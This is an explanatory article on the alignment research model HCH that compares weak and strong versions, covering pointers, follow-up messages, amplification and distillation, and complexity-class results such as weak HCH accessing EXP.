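# Weak and strong HCH: what changes when the people in the tree can pass messages, pointers and state

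## What is HCH, and why are there two versions of it?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised model of a person who answers questions with the help of copies of herself, each of whom has the same help. It is used in research on AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Paul Christiano named and defined it in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a short post he published on 29 January 2016 and again on the forum LessWrong in November 2018. In weak HCH, the copies exchange only plain questions and answers. In strong HCH, a person can also return to a copy she has already consulted, and messages can contain pointers, which are short labels that stand for data or for another copy. The recipient can pass a pointer on without opening it.

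The definition starts with a person who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as she would if she had such a machine herself. Asking it is therefore the same as asking a copy of herself, and since that copy has a machine too, the copy can ask further copies, without end. These consultations form a tree in which each node is a copy working on one question, and the root is the node that receives the original question. Answers arrive instantly as far as the asker can tell. Ought, a research organisation that studies how to split up cognitive work, notes in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* that if answers took real time, the whole tree would have only as long to think as the root has.

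A commenter under Christiano's post gave an example. The root receives a mathematical conjecture she cannot prove, but sees that she could prove it with lemmas A, B and C, so she asks for each separately. The node working on A finds that she needs three smaller lemmas. The node who gets the first of these proves it and returns the proof, and the results are passed back up the tree. Each node exchanges messages only with those directly above and below her, so the tree might prove the same useful lemma thousands of times in different branches, without any node knowing that another had already done it.

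Another commenter asked how the process ever ends, since if the person responds to a hard question by handing it to the machine, every copy does the same and nobody does any work. HCH does nothing to rule this out, so the quality of the tree's answers depends on the policy the person follows. One policy that works is to answer the questions she can and split the rest into smaller ones. The same commenter objected that this yields only what the unaided person would have said anyway, but faster. Defenders of the model don't see this as much of an objection, since they want HCH to capture roughly "what she would say if she could think for as long as she liked".

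### A stand-in for considered judgment

Christiano offered HCH as his best precise specification of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he acknowledged that it had many problems. Adam Shimi's *Epistemology of HCH* traces the idea to Christiano's earlier post *Implementing our considered judgment*, which gives both the motive and the mathematics. The motive is that a reliable way of answering questions is enough to steer a machine, because we can ask "What should the machine do?" and have the machine do that.

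Let J be any function from questions to answers. Suppose the person has a question Q, a few days, her ordinary tools and unlimited use of J, and let Rᴶ(Q) be the answer she produces. If J = Rᴶ, her answer with J's help is always the answer J would have given. J then reflects her considered judgment, because further reflection leaves it unchanged. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided that J's answers can be random.

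The theorem does not guarantee that there is only one solution. Suppose the person evaluates a chess position by asking about the positions that can follow it, and doesn't notice that the game can loop. The questions then form a circle, and any verdict is consistent as long as every question in the circle gets the same one. When a reader raised the general worry, Christiano agreed that HCH has a class of solutions unless the chain of questions always ends, and said he would not count on any method to find a good solution by luck.

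A separate question is whether HCH's output deserves to be called considered judgment. Christiano concedes in an earlier post that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would be about as bad as her first reaction, however many copies of herself she could consult. He replies that an adult with a few days knows to ask how to approach a question and has time to use the answer, so he thinks there is a good chance that adults are above a threshold that small children have not reached. Shimi raises a different worry, taken from Joe Collman's work on a related proposal, that a sufficiently public-spirited person might not answer the question. If she thinks a cure for a cancer matters more than what she was asked, she may return the cure instead, which would be valuable but would hardly be her considered judgment about the question.

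### A target for training

Nobody can run an infinite tree of people, so HCH has practical use only as something to approximate. Christiano defined versions that a machine could in principle implement. For a prediction algorithm P, for instance, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. This will generally be worse than P's prediction of what HCH would say, but it is easier to build. *Humans consulting HCH*, a differently worded Arbital copy of the post, explains the difficulty for the related case of a system that maximises a score. Conventional training would need the scores that HCH would give, which no one can supply because HCH is out of reach, but a person consulting the current machine can supply feedback.

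Amplification and distillation is the training loop that grew out of this. It begins with a weak model that its operators trust. In the amplification step, a person breaks a question into parts and gives them to many copies of the model. This combined system is slower and uses more compute, but it answers better than any single copy. In the distillation step, a new model learns to give such answers directly, partly by imitating the amplified system and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the amplified system scores its answers. The new model then replaces the old one and the loop repeats. The first round yields something like a person with one layer of helpers, the next adds a second layer, and the infinite tree is the limit if distillation loses nothing. In practice each distillation loses something, and *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Alex Zhu, 2018) describes the loop as two steps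 forward and one step back.

*Implementing our considered judgment* already contains a small version of the loop. A predictor keeps a log of questions and answers. Ninety-nine times in a hundred, it predicts what Christiano would say. The hundredth time, he answers a training question himself, consulting the predictor as he goes, and adds his answer to the log. If the predictions are perfect, J = Rᴶ, and he has reached the fixed point without working through more than one level of the tree. His first version drew the training questions at random. Nearly all random strings are gibberish, so a predictor could get 99.999% of them right and still fail on every meaningful question. He fixed this by drawing training questions from the kind that actually come up.

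According to Zhu's FAQ, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, no agent in the loop ever thinks like an HCH tree. The distilled models are general learners with no such structure inside them, and the resemblance appears only during amplification, when copies of a model divide up a task. The hope was that the models would think in ways an HCH would approve of, though Zhu admitted that he was still confused about what that meant after many rounds of clarification with Christiano. The tree is therefore the target of training, and arguments about it apply to a trained model only to the extent that training reaches that target.

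The target is worth aiming at only if people can solve large problems through many small pieces of thinking done separately, a hypothesis called factored cognition. Zhu argues that a tree can emulate one person thinking for a long time, and therefore a team, a company and an economy. He also gives a calculation based on assumed figures, not measurements. If someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and each 20-point drop in IQ multiplied the time by 100, then someone with an IQ of 120 could prove it in two billion years. Zhu acknowledges that some tasks are hard to break down. Go reduces to a tree search, but a person translating between languages may have to rely on statistical regularities that she cannot break down further. The calculation is also for a single mind that keeps what it learns for two billion years, and a weak tree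 contains no such mind.

### Why one question and one answer were not enough

A node in weak HCH knows nothing about the wider problem beyond what her question contains. When she answers, anything she worked out but left out of the answer is lost. If someone asks a related question later, a fresh copy of her starts without that work.

*Implementing our considered judgment* caps each question and each answer at one gigabyte and shows how to run a computation of any length within that cap. Each node carries out a single step, then asks for the result of the remaining computation. But the whole state of the computation has to fit into one question, so the method only covers computations that use at most a gigabyte of memory. The cap is far lower when a person has to read the question. Ought considers workers who have 15 minutes each, and observes that such a scheme would fail even to sort a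 list of a million items, because there is no way to communicate the list to the first worker. Ought solves this with pointers, which let the first worker receive a label for the list and pass labels for parts of it to others.

Learning is the harder case. Zhu asked how a tree built from a person who knows no calculus could design a rocket. Someone in the tree has to learn calculus, but in weak HCH that person is gone once she answers, and all that remains is what she could write down for a reader who hasn't learned it. Zhu thought weak HCH would struggle to overcome this. He thought strong HCH could do it by keeping the knowledge in a shared external memory, with the people serving as workers "much like ants in an ant colony", though he was unsure of the details.

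A reader asked Christiano what a limited tree could achieve. The example had one day per person, ten questions each and ten levels, which makes about 1.1 billion person-days, or some three million years of work. Christiano's rough guess was that such a tree could start out ignorant of calculus and arrive at general relativity, at least in a stronger model whose nodes may use pointers, and he noted that most people were less optimistic. The reader answered that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus and asked what a typical day inside the tree would look like. Christiano did not reply in that thread, so his guess has no worked example to support it. It does show that by 2018 he was making his stronger claims about a tree that used more than plain questions and answers.

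### How the names came about

The richer version had its own post on Christiano's blog, *Strong HCH*. Later authors agree that it expanded what nodes may send each other, but they describe the addition differently. Ought credits the post with internal dialogue, in which a node can point to a helper and send her follow-up messages. A summary in a 2019 forum discussion includes both dialogue with helpers and messages that contain pointers to other agents. Zhu goes further, writing that people in the tree communicate directly and "read and write to some shared external memory", which he says is enough to implement any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Sending follow-up messages to a helper is different from sharing a memory with everyone in the tree, so a claim about "strong HCH" may hold for one and fail for the other.

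The original version became known as weak HCH after the strong version was introduced, but writers have not used "HCH" consistently. Zhu warned in 2018 that most people took "HCH" to mean the weak version, while Christiano himself now meant the strong one. Shimi later used "HCH" for either version because he thought the same questions were worth asking about both, though he acknowledged that the answers could differ. When an author writes only "HCH", readers have to infer which version is meant from what the nodes do.

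Both weak and strong HCH branch, and they differ in what may pass along the branches. An answer in that 2019 forum discussion originally claimed that only the strong tree branches, and that weak HCH uses linear recursion, with each node asking just one further node. Linear recursion works for computing a factorial, where a node can find 5! by asking for 4! and multiplying by five. It is a poor fit for a question such as whether to have laser eye surgery, where cost, risk and benefit call for separate subquestions. A reader raised the surgery example, and pointed out that Christiano had talked about a branching factor under the original post and that Zhu pictured weak HCH as an infinite tree. The respondent reread Zhu's FAQ and the *Strong HCH* post, agreed that the claim was mistaken and removed it.

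Complexity classes are a standard way in theoretical computer science to measure how much that difference matters. Each class is a set of problems grouped by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the question. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and EXP contains those it can solve in a number of steps that grows at most exponentially with that length. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (Evan Hubinger, 2020) applies these classes to the weak version. Such results require replacing the human in HCH with a mathematical object, and Shimi doubts that anyone can formally specify a human. The theorems are therefore about trees of idealised reasoners, and they apply to people only to the extent that people can follow the same procedures.

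## What may a person in the tree do under each version?

Under the weak rules, a node may do four things:

- read the question she receives
- ask subquestions in plain text, each of which goes to a fresh copy of her
- read the answers that come back
- reply once, after which she is gone

Ought pictures this as a workspace with the question at the top, a body where subquestions and answers accumulate, and a space for the reply. Its example is the question "What is 351 * 5019?" The node asks one copy for 300 × 5,019 and another for 50 × 5,019, and gets 1,505,700 and 250,950. She asks a third copy to add these two numbers and 5,019, and replies with 1,761,669. Each copy has the same kind of workspace and can ask subquestions of her own, but doesn't know that her calculation has anything to do with 351.

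A node can put whatever she likes into her messages, which partly makes up for this isolation. A commenter under Christiano's post suggested passing down the whole chain of questions so far, so that a node can notice when a problem depends on itself. A node who is stuck can also reply that she made no progress. But she can't ask her parent what a question meant. She can guess, or use her one reply to say that the question is unclear, and then the parent has to write a better one for a new node.

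The rules also need limits. Another commenter, Rafael Harth, described HCH as a family of schemes with two settings, the person and the time each copy gets. A copy's clock stops while she waits for an answer. A message cap also limits the length of any message a node may read or write. The cap has to be the same throughout the tree, because if each node could send questions twice as long as the one she received, questions ten levels down could be about a thousand times as long as the original. In mathematical treatments the cap depends on the length of the root question, while for real people it depends on how much someone can read and understand in the time she has. A finite tree also needs a limit on the number of calls. Ought would give the root a budget of calls and let her assign part of it to each subquestion, and each copy would return what she didn't use with her answer.

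### What the strong rules add

Strong HCH keeps these actions, except that a reply no longer has to be a node's last. It adds up to three powers, depending on the author:

- follow-up messages, which let a node return to a copy she has already consulted and ask her something else
- pointers to data, which let a node send and receive labels for material too long to fit in a message
- pointers to nodes, which let a node put a label for one copy into a message to another, who can then consult that copy directly

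A tree can have pointers to data without follow-up messages, or the reverse. Pointers to nodes are of little use without follow-up messages, since a label for someone is mainly a way to write to her.

Ought marks pointers to data with a hash sign. To send part of a message as a pointer, the sender puts that part in square brackets. If she writes "What is [300] * [5019]?", the recipient sees "What is #1 * #2?" The recipient can ask another copy whether #1 equals 1 and, if it does, reply with #2 without opening either pointer. She can also open #2, which shows her 5019.

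Opening a pointer reveals one layer, which may contain more pointers. Ought gives the example of a novel whose first pointer opens to show the first sentence and a pointer to the rest, which opens to show the second sentence and another pointer, and so on. A one-line question can therefore include a whole book, while the text any node sees at once stays within the cap. Ought adds that pointers and recursion together make the system computationally universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation a computer can.

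### What a follow-up message does to its recipient

Pointers to nodes start with an at sign. In Ought's example, a node first gives the command "Instantiate" and gets back @1, a pointer to a copy who has not yet seen any messages. The node asks @1 for the size of a football field and gets back an answer and a new pointer, @2. This points to the copy as she is after the exchange, with the question and her answer in mind. The node then asks @2 "What about a soccer field?" and gets back an answer and a third pointer, @3.

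All three pointers still work. Each is a snapshot, a saved state of a node that others can consult repeatedly without changing it. If the node sent "What about a soccer field?" to @1, the copy there would not know what the question was about, because nobody has mentioned football at @1. If the node went back to @2 and asked about a rugby pitch, it would get another pointer, to a copy who knows about football and rugby but has never heard the question about soccer.

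A node in strong HCH can consult nodes that aren't her children because she consults snapshots of them, so the tree needs no shared editable state (a record that several nodes can change). Ought gives the sample message "Let @2 and @3 debate question #1 and return a list of their arguments." The recipient created neither debater and may not know what #1 contains, but she can put the question to both, pass their arguments back and forth, and return the list. Someone in a distant part of the tree could use the same two snapshots for a different debate at the same time, and neither debate would affect the other, whichever started first.

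The same holds when a message goes up the tree. Ought mentions a node asking her parent which unit of measurement would be most useful in the answer. If the question goes to a snapshot of the parent, the snapshot can explain what she wants, but the parent waiting for the answer won't remember the conversation and will learn of it only if the answer mentions it.

Ought keeps things this way so that it can tell each person her job in one sentence: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." That instruction works as long as she affects the rest of the tree only through what she returns. If she could also alter something that a stranger will read later, she would have to consider what the stranger expects to find there, which the instruction doesn't cover. Pointers to nodes do require extending the instruction slightly, because a snapshot of a person may receive questions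 from people who didn't create her. The natural extension is that she should help whoever is asking.

### A court record in both versions

Suppose the question is whether any two witnesses in a 2,000-page court record contradict each other, and messages are capped at two pages.

The weak tree can't begin, because everything its nodes know about the case has to come in through the root question, which holds only a thousandth of the record. Adding copies, time or levels won't help, because no node can quote a page that nobody above her has seen. Someone outside the tree could condense the record to two pages beforehand, but she would have to find out which details conflict, which is most of the task.

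An obvious remedy is to let every node look up pages of the record by number. The tree can then solve the problem by brute force. The root asks copies to compare pages 1 to 1,000 with pages 1,001 to 2,000 and to check each half on its own. The copies keep dividing the ranges until each has at most two pages to read. About two million nodes do the reading, one for each of the 1,999,000 pairs of pages and one for each of the 2,000 single pages, since a page might contain a contradiction by itself.

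A page number is a kind of pointer, since a node can divide a range of pages and pass on the halves without reading them. Ought similarly notes that a book on a screen with arrows for turning the page involves pointers, even though the reader never sees a label. Ought would also let nodes look things up in Google or Wikipedia, as long as the information there changes slowly compared with the time the tree takes. So a tree of people with access to a library isn't strictly weak HCH, even if they exchange only plain questions and answers. The person in Christiano's earliest sketch of the model had her ordinary tools, and if those included a library, she already had the use of pointers that belongs to the strong version.

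Page numbers can only label what was on the shelf at the beginning, but full pointers can also label what the nodes produce. Suppose each page has five statements worth recording, or 10,000 in all. At 40 to a page, a list of them would run to 250 pages, far too long for anyone to return under the cap. With pointers, the root receives the question and a pointer to the record, and asks a copy to list the statements in it. The copy opens the pointer and finds two more, one for each half of the record. The copy asks for a list of the statements in each half, gets back two pointers, and replies with "the first list followed by the second", without having read either. Eleven rounds of halving reach single pages, where somebody reads the text and writes down what the witness claims.

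The root can now have the list sorted by event. To merge two sorted lists, a node opens only the first entry of each, decides which comes first, and asks a copy to merge what is left. If the 10,000 statements fall into 500 events with 20 statements each, sorting reduces the pairs to compare from almost 50 million to 95,000. Sorting can go wrong. If two nodes file statements about the same vehicle, one under "the van" and the other under "the white lorry", nobody will compare them. Pointers get around the limit on length, but the sorting still depends on the judgment of people who each see very little.

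### When it helps to go back to page 812

A follow-up message helps when the node who did some work knows something she didn't write down. Suppose that on page 812 a porter testifies that the van had gone by the time Harris came back. The record mentions two men called Harris. The node reading the page opens a few earlier pages, asks some subquestions, and concludes that the porter means the elder one. In the list, she writes only that the porter says the van left before Harris returned.

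Much later, a node in another branch compares this with page 1,344, where a driver says the van stood in the yard until six. Whether the two conflict depends on which Harris it was and when he got back. If the entry for page 812 includes a pointer to the node who wrote it, the second node can ask her.

With pointers to data alone, the second node could send a fresh copy to page 812, but that copy would have to work out again which Harris the porter meant. In the idealised tree this takes no time, and the fresh copy is the same person, so she may well come to the same conclusion. The follow-up matters more if the entry is ambiguous. Nobody can tell from the page whether "left" in the entry was meant to cover a van that the porter saw leaving or only one that he noticed was missing. A fresh copy can form her own view of what the porter meant, but only the node who wrote the entry knows what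 she meant by it.

Many nodes can question the same snapshot in this way, and each meets her exactly as she was when she finished the page. This is a drawback when she is wrong. If the second node convinces her that it was the younger Harris after all, the node behind the new pointer knows this, but the snapshot in the list still believes it was the elder, as does anyone who has already relied on the entry. The correction appears only in the second node's reply, unless somebody higher up orders a new list.

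### Edits and persistent workspaces

Ought's taxonomy also includes mechanisms that let work change after someone has done it. The simplest lets people edit a workspace instead of only adding to it. In Ought's example, a person is estimating how many dimes would fill a bathtub. In her workspace, register A holds the volume of a dime and register B lists five approaches to the problem. She asks for all five to be tried and sends the result to register A, where it overwrites the volume of the dime.

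If the same person continues, she may remember the volume. A new worker sees only the current version, so deletions widen the gap between one person thinking for a long time and a series of people standing in for her. Ought suggests accepting this and giving each person 15 minutes to make a single change to a workspace, without expecting her to finish the task. Each edit still affects only one workspace, and once someone submits the reply, the work behind it is final.

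Persistent workspaces remove that last restriction. Each workspace stays open after it produces a reply, and people keep returning to make small improvements. A workspace might begin with the question "How many cars are there in the U.S.?" and the reply "I don't know". When someone changes a reply, the system updates the parent workspace and marks it as stale, meaning that somebody needs to look at it again. When someone rewords a subquestion, the same happens to the workspace below. A correction to page 812 would now change the entry and make the comparison with page 1,344 stale. The root's answer would eventually become stale too if it depended on the comparison.

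Ought wants this persistence because a mistake by the root makes the whole answer wrong, and a mistake lower down can do the same if the people who use the result aren't careful. But persistence also means that the tree no longer has an obvious order of work. Normally one workspace at a time is waiting for an action. Here somebody could improve any of them, and an algorithm has to choose which, because each person sees only one. Ought thinks that looping over all the workspaces might be good enough in theory, but it leaves open how budgets should work and exactly how persistence makes the system more reliable.

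Some things change whether or not the designers want them to. For example, each question a live witness hears may affect her next answer, and nobody can return her to her earlier state. For such cases, including conversations with a user, Ought proposes pointers that nobody can copy. A node who passes one on loses it. Sending a message uses up the pointer, and the reply comes with a new one, so only one node at a time can talk to the witness. Alternatively, an ordinary pointer can refer to a record of everything the witness has said so far, with the whole tree run again each time she says something new. The taxonomy also covers a command for inspecting an entire computation, and meta-execution, which replaces each node with a whole tree of people.

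### Real people can't be snapshots

A node that is a program can be a true snapshot because software can be saved and copied exactly, but a person's state of mind can't be saved and resumed later. The workaround in Ought's taxonomy is to save the workspace and let it stand for the person. When a follow-up message arrives, a new worker reads the saved workspace, tries to get into roughly the same frame of mind as the earlier worker, and answers. If five follow-ups go to one pointer, five different workers may handle them. A workspace with room for only one question and one reply can't record a conversation, so Ought turns it into a running log of what the worker saw and did.

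The same difficulty affects the weak version once the workers are real people and answers take time. Ought considers three ways of handling a worker who is waiting for an answer. Stopping her clock gives her extra time to think, which breaks the limit the experiment is about. Asking her to write a small program in advance to combine the answers restricts what she can do with them. Replacing her with a new worker after each subquestion loses whatever she had in her head, but Ought prefers this option, provided she can leave notes.

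With people, then, a follow-up message amounts to a new question to a new worker, with a pointer to the old workspace. This removes much of what made the follow-up useful on page 812. If the first worker noted that the porter meant the elder Harris and gave her reasons, her successor can say so. If she wrote only the short entry, her successor has to search the earlier pages again and can only guess what the entry meant by "left". An experiment in which human workers answer follow-ups therefore tests how well people write and read notes, and it may understate what true snapshots could do.

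### Which of these powers make a tree "strong"?

Authors who write about strong HCH include different parts of this.

| Source | Follow-up messages | Pointers to data | Pointers to nodes | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought | Yes | Treated as a separate mechanism | Yes | No |
| Summary in the 2019 forum discussion | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes | No |
| *Paul's research agenda FAQ* | Direct communication between nodes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |
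| *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* | No | Yes, to text | No | No |

The last of these, a 2020 post by Evan Hubinger, has the most exact definitions. In his weak version, questions and answers can be any finite strings of natural language. He models the person as a procedure whose running time is at most some fixed power of the question's length, which also limits the length of her answer. In his strong version, the strings may also contain pointers to any amount of text, which may itself contain pointers. His nodes never receive a follow-up message and never learn of each other's existence. When he lists strong HCH above weak HCH in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, the difference comes entirely from pointers to text.

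The shared memory in the FAQ is harder to classify. If nodes write to it directly, so that the next person can find one person's note, it is shared editable state, and Ought's simple instruction no longer covers what a node should do. If each write instead produces a pointer to a new version and leaves the old one unchanged, the memory is just another use of pointers to data. Zhu's wording sounds more like direct writing, but he doesn't specify the mechanism. In the court record example, direct writing would mean that a node who misread page 812 could mislead people in every branch who later consulted the memory, including people who had never received a message that led back to her.

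## Which problems can the weak version solve?

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Evan Hubinger imagines an idealised person who can solve the yes-or-no problems in the class P on her own, and works out how much more she can solve with the help of a trained model. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the question's length. Hubinger says that a way of training a model "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the person has a strategy under which every optimal model answers correctly. A model is optimal if no other model could do better on the training objective, given that strategy. The person can consult the model while she works, and only her own work counts towards her time limit. Hubinger puts no limit on the model's power.

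For weak HCH, the objective is imitation. Training draws questions from a distribution that gives every possible question some chance, and scores the model by the probability it gives to the answer the person would write with the model's help. To get the best possible score, the model must give exactly the person's answer to every question. This is the condition J = Rᴶ from Christiano's early sketch, so an optimal model answers as the infinite tree would. Hubinger gets the same results for a version in which the person scores the model's answers instead of writing her own. The person works out what she would have said with the model's help, and lowers the model's score the further its answer is from that.

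"Accessing" a class is a weaker result than it may sound. The strategy can be different for each problem, and in Hubinger's proofs it consists of carrying out a program that solves the problem, so someone must already have that program. The person also can't necessarily check the answers, and she can trust them only if she knows that the model is optimal. Hubinger points to the same gap in debate, where two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Debate reaches PSPACE if both sides play perfectly, but if the judge has to be able to verify the result, it reaches only NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check once found.

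All of Hubinger's results are lower bounds. They show that a scheme solves at least the problems in some class, though it may solve more. A scheme may rank low on his list only because nobody has thought of a better strategy for it, and weak HCH moved up the list after someone found one.

### Passing on the whole tape

Hubinger's first proof shows that weak HCH accesses PSPACE. It makes precise the method in Christiano's early sketch, where each node carries out one step of a computation. The nodes simulate a Turing machine, which has a tape divided into cells with one symbol in each, a head that sits over one cell, and a finite number of internal states. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head. Based on that symbol and the current state, a fixed table determines which symbol the machine writes there, whether the head moves left or right, and which state comes next. The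 machine stops when it enters a state marked "accept" or "reject".

The root writes out the machine's starting position (its state and the contents of its tape) and asks a copy for the outcome. A node who receives a position applies the table once. If the machine stops, she returns "accept" or "reject". If it doesn't, she asks a fresh copy for the outcome from the new position and returns that copy's answer.

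Suppose the machine checks whether a row of 1s has even length. It starts in the state "even", switches between "even" and "odd" at each 1, and moves right until it reaches a blank. If the tape holds three 1s, the root asks about the state "even" with the head on the first 1. The node who gets that question asks about "odd" with the head on the second 1, the next asks about "even" with the head on the third, and the next asks about "odd" with the head on the blank. The last node replies "reject", and the others pass this up unchanged.

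The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. A node who receives a position one step from the end gives the right answer herself. A node with more steps to go passes on the answer for a position one step closer to the end, so if that answer is right, hers is too. Since the machine eventually stops, no question in the chain leads back to itself, and only one set of answers is consistent.

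As in Christiano's sketch, memory is the limit. A node has time to copy the tape into her question only if the tape is no longer than a fixed power of the original question's length, so the proof covers only PSPACE. The machine's running time doesn't have to meet this bound. A tape of 100 cells with two possible symbols in each can have 2¹⁰⁰ different contents, and a machine might go through all of them before stopping. The nodes form a single, unbranched chain as long as the run.

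### Asking about one cell at a time

A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that nodes can ask what a particular cell held at a particular time, or whether the head was there, instead of carrying the whole tape. If the machine runs for up to 2^(cnᵏ) steps on a question of length n, where c and k are constants, the numbers for the time and the cell have only about nᵏ digits. Each question depends on a few others about earlier times, and a node can answer directly for time 0. Weak HCH therefore accesses EXP. Hubinger agreed that he had understated what amplification could do. He was already adapting one of his own proofs to show this, and he published the result on 22 July 2020.

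The commenter's two kinds of question can become one: "What is in cell x at time t?" The answer gives the symbol in the cell and, if the head is there, the machine's state. The head moves by at most one cell per step, so the answer depends only on cells x − 1, x and x + 1 at time t − 1. A node follows these rules:

- If t is 0, she reads the answer off the original problem, which fills the first cells of the tape. The other cells are blank, and the head is on cell 0 in the starting state.
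- If t is greater than 0, she asks about the three cells at time t − 1.
- If the head was on cell x, she returns the symbol that the machine wrote there, and adds the new state if the head stayed.
- If the head was on a neighbouring cell and moved to x, she returns the symbol already in x and adds the new state.
- Otherwise, she returns what was in cell x before.

For example, suppose that when a machine reads a 0 in state A, it writes a 1, moves right and stays in state A. At time 50, the head is on cell 7 in state A, and cells 7 and 8 both hold a 0. A node working out cell 7 at time 51 asks about cells 6, 7 and 8 at time 50, learns that the head was on cell 7, and answers "1". A node working out cell 8 at time 51 learns that the head was on cell 7 and has moved right, so she answers "0, with the head here in state A". A node working out cell 30 finds no head nearby and returns whatever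 cell 30 held at time 50.

The root needs only one question. She uses the length of the problem to work out an upper limit T on the running time, then asks what is in cell 0 at time T. This works if the machine returns to cell 0 before it stops and then stays there, and any program can be rewritten to do so.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves the same result for language models that call themselves. Each call opens a fresh context and returns only its final answer to the calling context. Such a model can solve any problem solvable in time exponential in s, while each context holds only the problem and an amount of extra text proportional to s. The paper also proves that a fixed Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can carry out every node's step. The individual nodes therefore need very little ability, and the model's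 power comes from the number of calls and how they are combined.

Hubinger's own version numbers the cells from the head instead of from a fixed starting point, and its rules contain two slips, neither of which affects the theorem. The first occurs when a node needs the symbol in the cell that the head has just left. The printed rule takes it from the answer about the head's position one step earlier, but that answer contains the symbol the machine read there, which it has since overwritten. The simulation therefore loses anything the machine writes and moves away from in the same step. Yang and colleagues' corresponding rule fixes this by returning the newly written symbol. The printed rule does work for machines that never write and move in the same step, and any machine can be converted into one of these by at most doubling its number of steps. The second slip is that Hubinger's rules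 start with a blank tape and never put the problem on it, which the rule for time 0 above corrects.

### What a simulation costs

In 1,000 steps, the head can move at most 1,000 cells from where it started, so there are 2,001 cells and 1,001 moments to ask about. That makes about two million distinct questions, and only about half of them have answers that can affect what is in cell 0 at the end.

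The number of calls is much greater, because nodes in different branches ask the same questions. The node working on cell 0 at time 1,000 asks about cells −1, 0 and 1 at time 999. All three nodes that receive these questions ask about cell 0 at time 998, so three nodes work on the same question. The number of nodes triples with each step back in time. If nobody reuses an answer, about 3¹⁰⁰⁰ nodes, or roughly 10⁴⁷⁷, read symbols off the original problem. Yang and colleagues point out that storing and reusing answers, which their basic model doesn't include, would cut this repetition.

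A trained model effectively stores answers, since it can reply to each question without working through the calls beneath it. For a model that has learned the strategy, the relevant number is therefore closer to two million than to 3¹⁰⁰⁰. Passing on the whole tape needs only about 1,000 nodes for the same run, so asking about one cell at a time is worthwhile only when the tape is too long to fit in a message.

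For example, in a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the machine may write on about 2¹⁰⁰ cells, which is more than any node could read. But a node can write the time in 101 binary digits and the cell's position in about as many, plus one to show whether it is left or right of the start. Even with a short problem statement attached, her question is only a few hundred bits long. The tree still has to be 2¹⁰⁰ levels deep, and there are about 2²⁰¹ distinct questions.

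The strategy still doesn't help with a problem that doesn't fit in a message, such as the 2,000-page court record. Yang and colleagues likewise say that when a detail is hidden in a long text, splitting up the reasoning helps only once the relevant text is in view.

### Why the weak tree can't go beyond EXP

Hubinger doesn't prove an upper bound for weak HCH, but a short derivation gives one if messages are capped at L bits. There are then fewer than 2ᴸ⁺¹ possible questions, and a computer can make a table with a row for each, with the answers left blank.

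The computer goes through the table row by row. For each question, it works out what the person would do and looks up the answers to her subquestions in the table. If all the answers she needs are there, it enters her reply; otherwise, it leaves the row for later. It repeats this until a complete pass adds nothing new.

Every pass except the last fills at least one row, so there are at most about 2ᴸ⁺¹ passes, each covering at most 2ᴸ⁺¹ rows. That is at most about 4 × 4ᴸ simulations of the person, each taking polynomial time. If L is a fixed power of the length of the root question, the computer finishes in exponential time, so every problem the tree solves is in EXP. With the lower bound, this means that weak HCH with a message cap solves exactly the problems in EXP.

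The derivation assumes that the person always gives the same answer to the same question and that every chain of questions ends. If a question depends on itself, its row stays blank. The derivation also needs the cap on question length. If each node could write a slightly longer question than the one it received, the nodes could pass on a growing tape, and the tree could simulate any program that eventually stops.

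Yang and colleagues prove a similar upper bound for a wide range of systems in which language models and tools call one another. If no call ever holds more than L symbols and the tools use at most exponential time, the whole system can solve only problems that a computer could solve in time exponential in L. A more elaborate program for managing the calls may make the system faster or more reliable, but no such program can get the system past this limit.

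### How the depth of the tree changes the answer

If the people work in polynomial time and there is a message cap, a tree of polynomial depth solves exactly the problems in PSPACE, and a tree with no depth limit solves exactly those in EXP. Geoffrey Irving, who with his colleagues first used complexity classes to compare such schemes, puts amplification at PSPACE, while Hubinger puts it at EXP. Both are right if they have different depths in mind.

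*Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) proves both results for a closely related machine. Its processes can split into several offspring, which run independently, report "accept" or "reject" to the parent, and end. Some parents accept if any of their offspring accept, and others only if all of them do. The machine is close to a weak tree whose nodes give only yes-or-no answers, since its "processes communicate only with their parent or offspring", as the paper puts it. Its running time is the length of the longest branch, which corresponds to the depth of the tree, and its memory is the space available to each process. Machines of this kind solve exactly the problems in PSPACE if their running time is polynomial, and exactly those in EXP if their memory is polynomial and their running time is unlimited.

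A tree of polynomial depth can't solve problems outside PSPACE because an ordinary computer can work through it one branch at a time. The computer needs to remember only the nodes between the root and its current position, and it can reuse the space when it moves to another branch. If the depth and each node's workspace are both polynomial, so is the total memory. This may take exponential time, but PSPACE limits only memory. If the tree is exponentially deep, even the path to a single node may be too long to store, so the computer needs something like the table that Chandra and colleagues use for this case. They list every possible state of a process, mark each one undecided, and update the list until nothing changes.

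Polynomial depth is also enough to solve everything in PSPACE, though Hubinger's proof uses a chain that can be exponentially long. Chandra and colleagues show how to shorten such a chain by repeatedly halving it, and their idea is easy to adapt to weak HCH. Suppose the person at a node has to work out a machine's position after 1,024 steps. She asks one copy for the position after 512 steps, then gives that position to another copy and asks for the position 512 steps later. Each level halves the number of steps, so nodes ten levels down carry out one step each, and a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps needs only 100 levels.

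Halving works only if the machine's configuration halfway through the run fits in a message. When the tape is too long, nodes have to ask about individual cells and work backwards one step at a time. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, but one that worked for every problem in EXP would mean that PSPACE equals EXP, and most researchers believe it doesn't.

| Depth of a weak tree with a message cap | Problems it can solve |
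|---|---|
| Constant | P |
| Polynomial | PSPACE |
| No limit | EXP |

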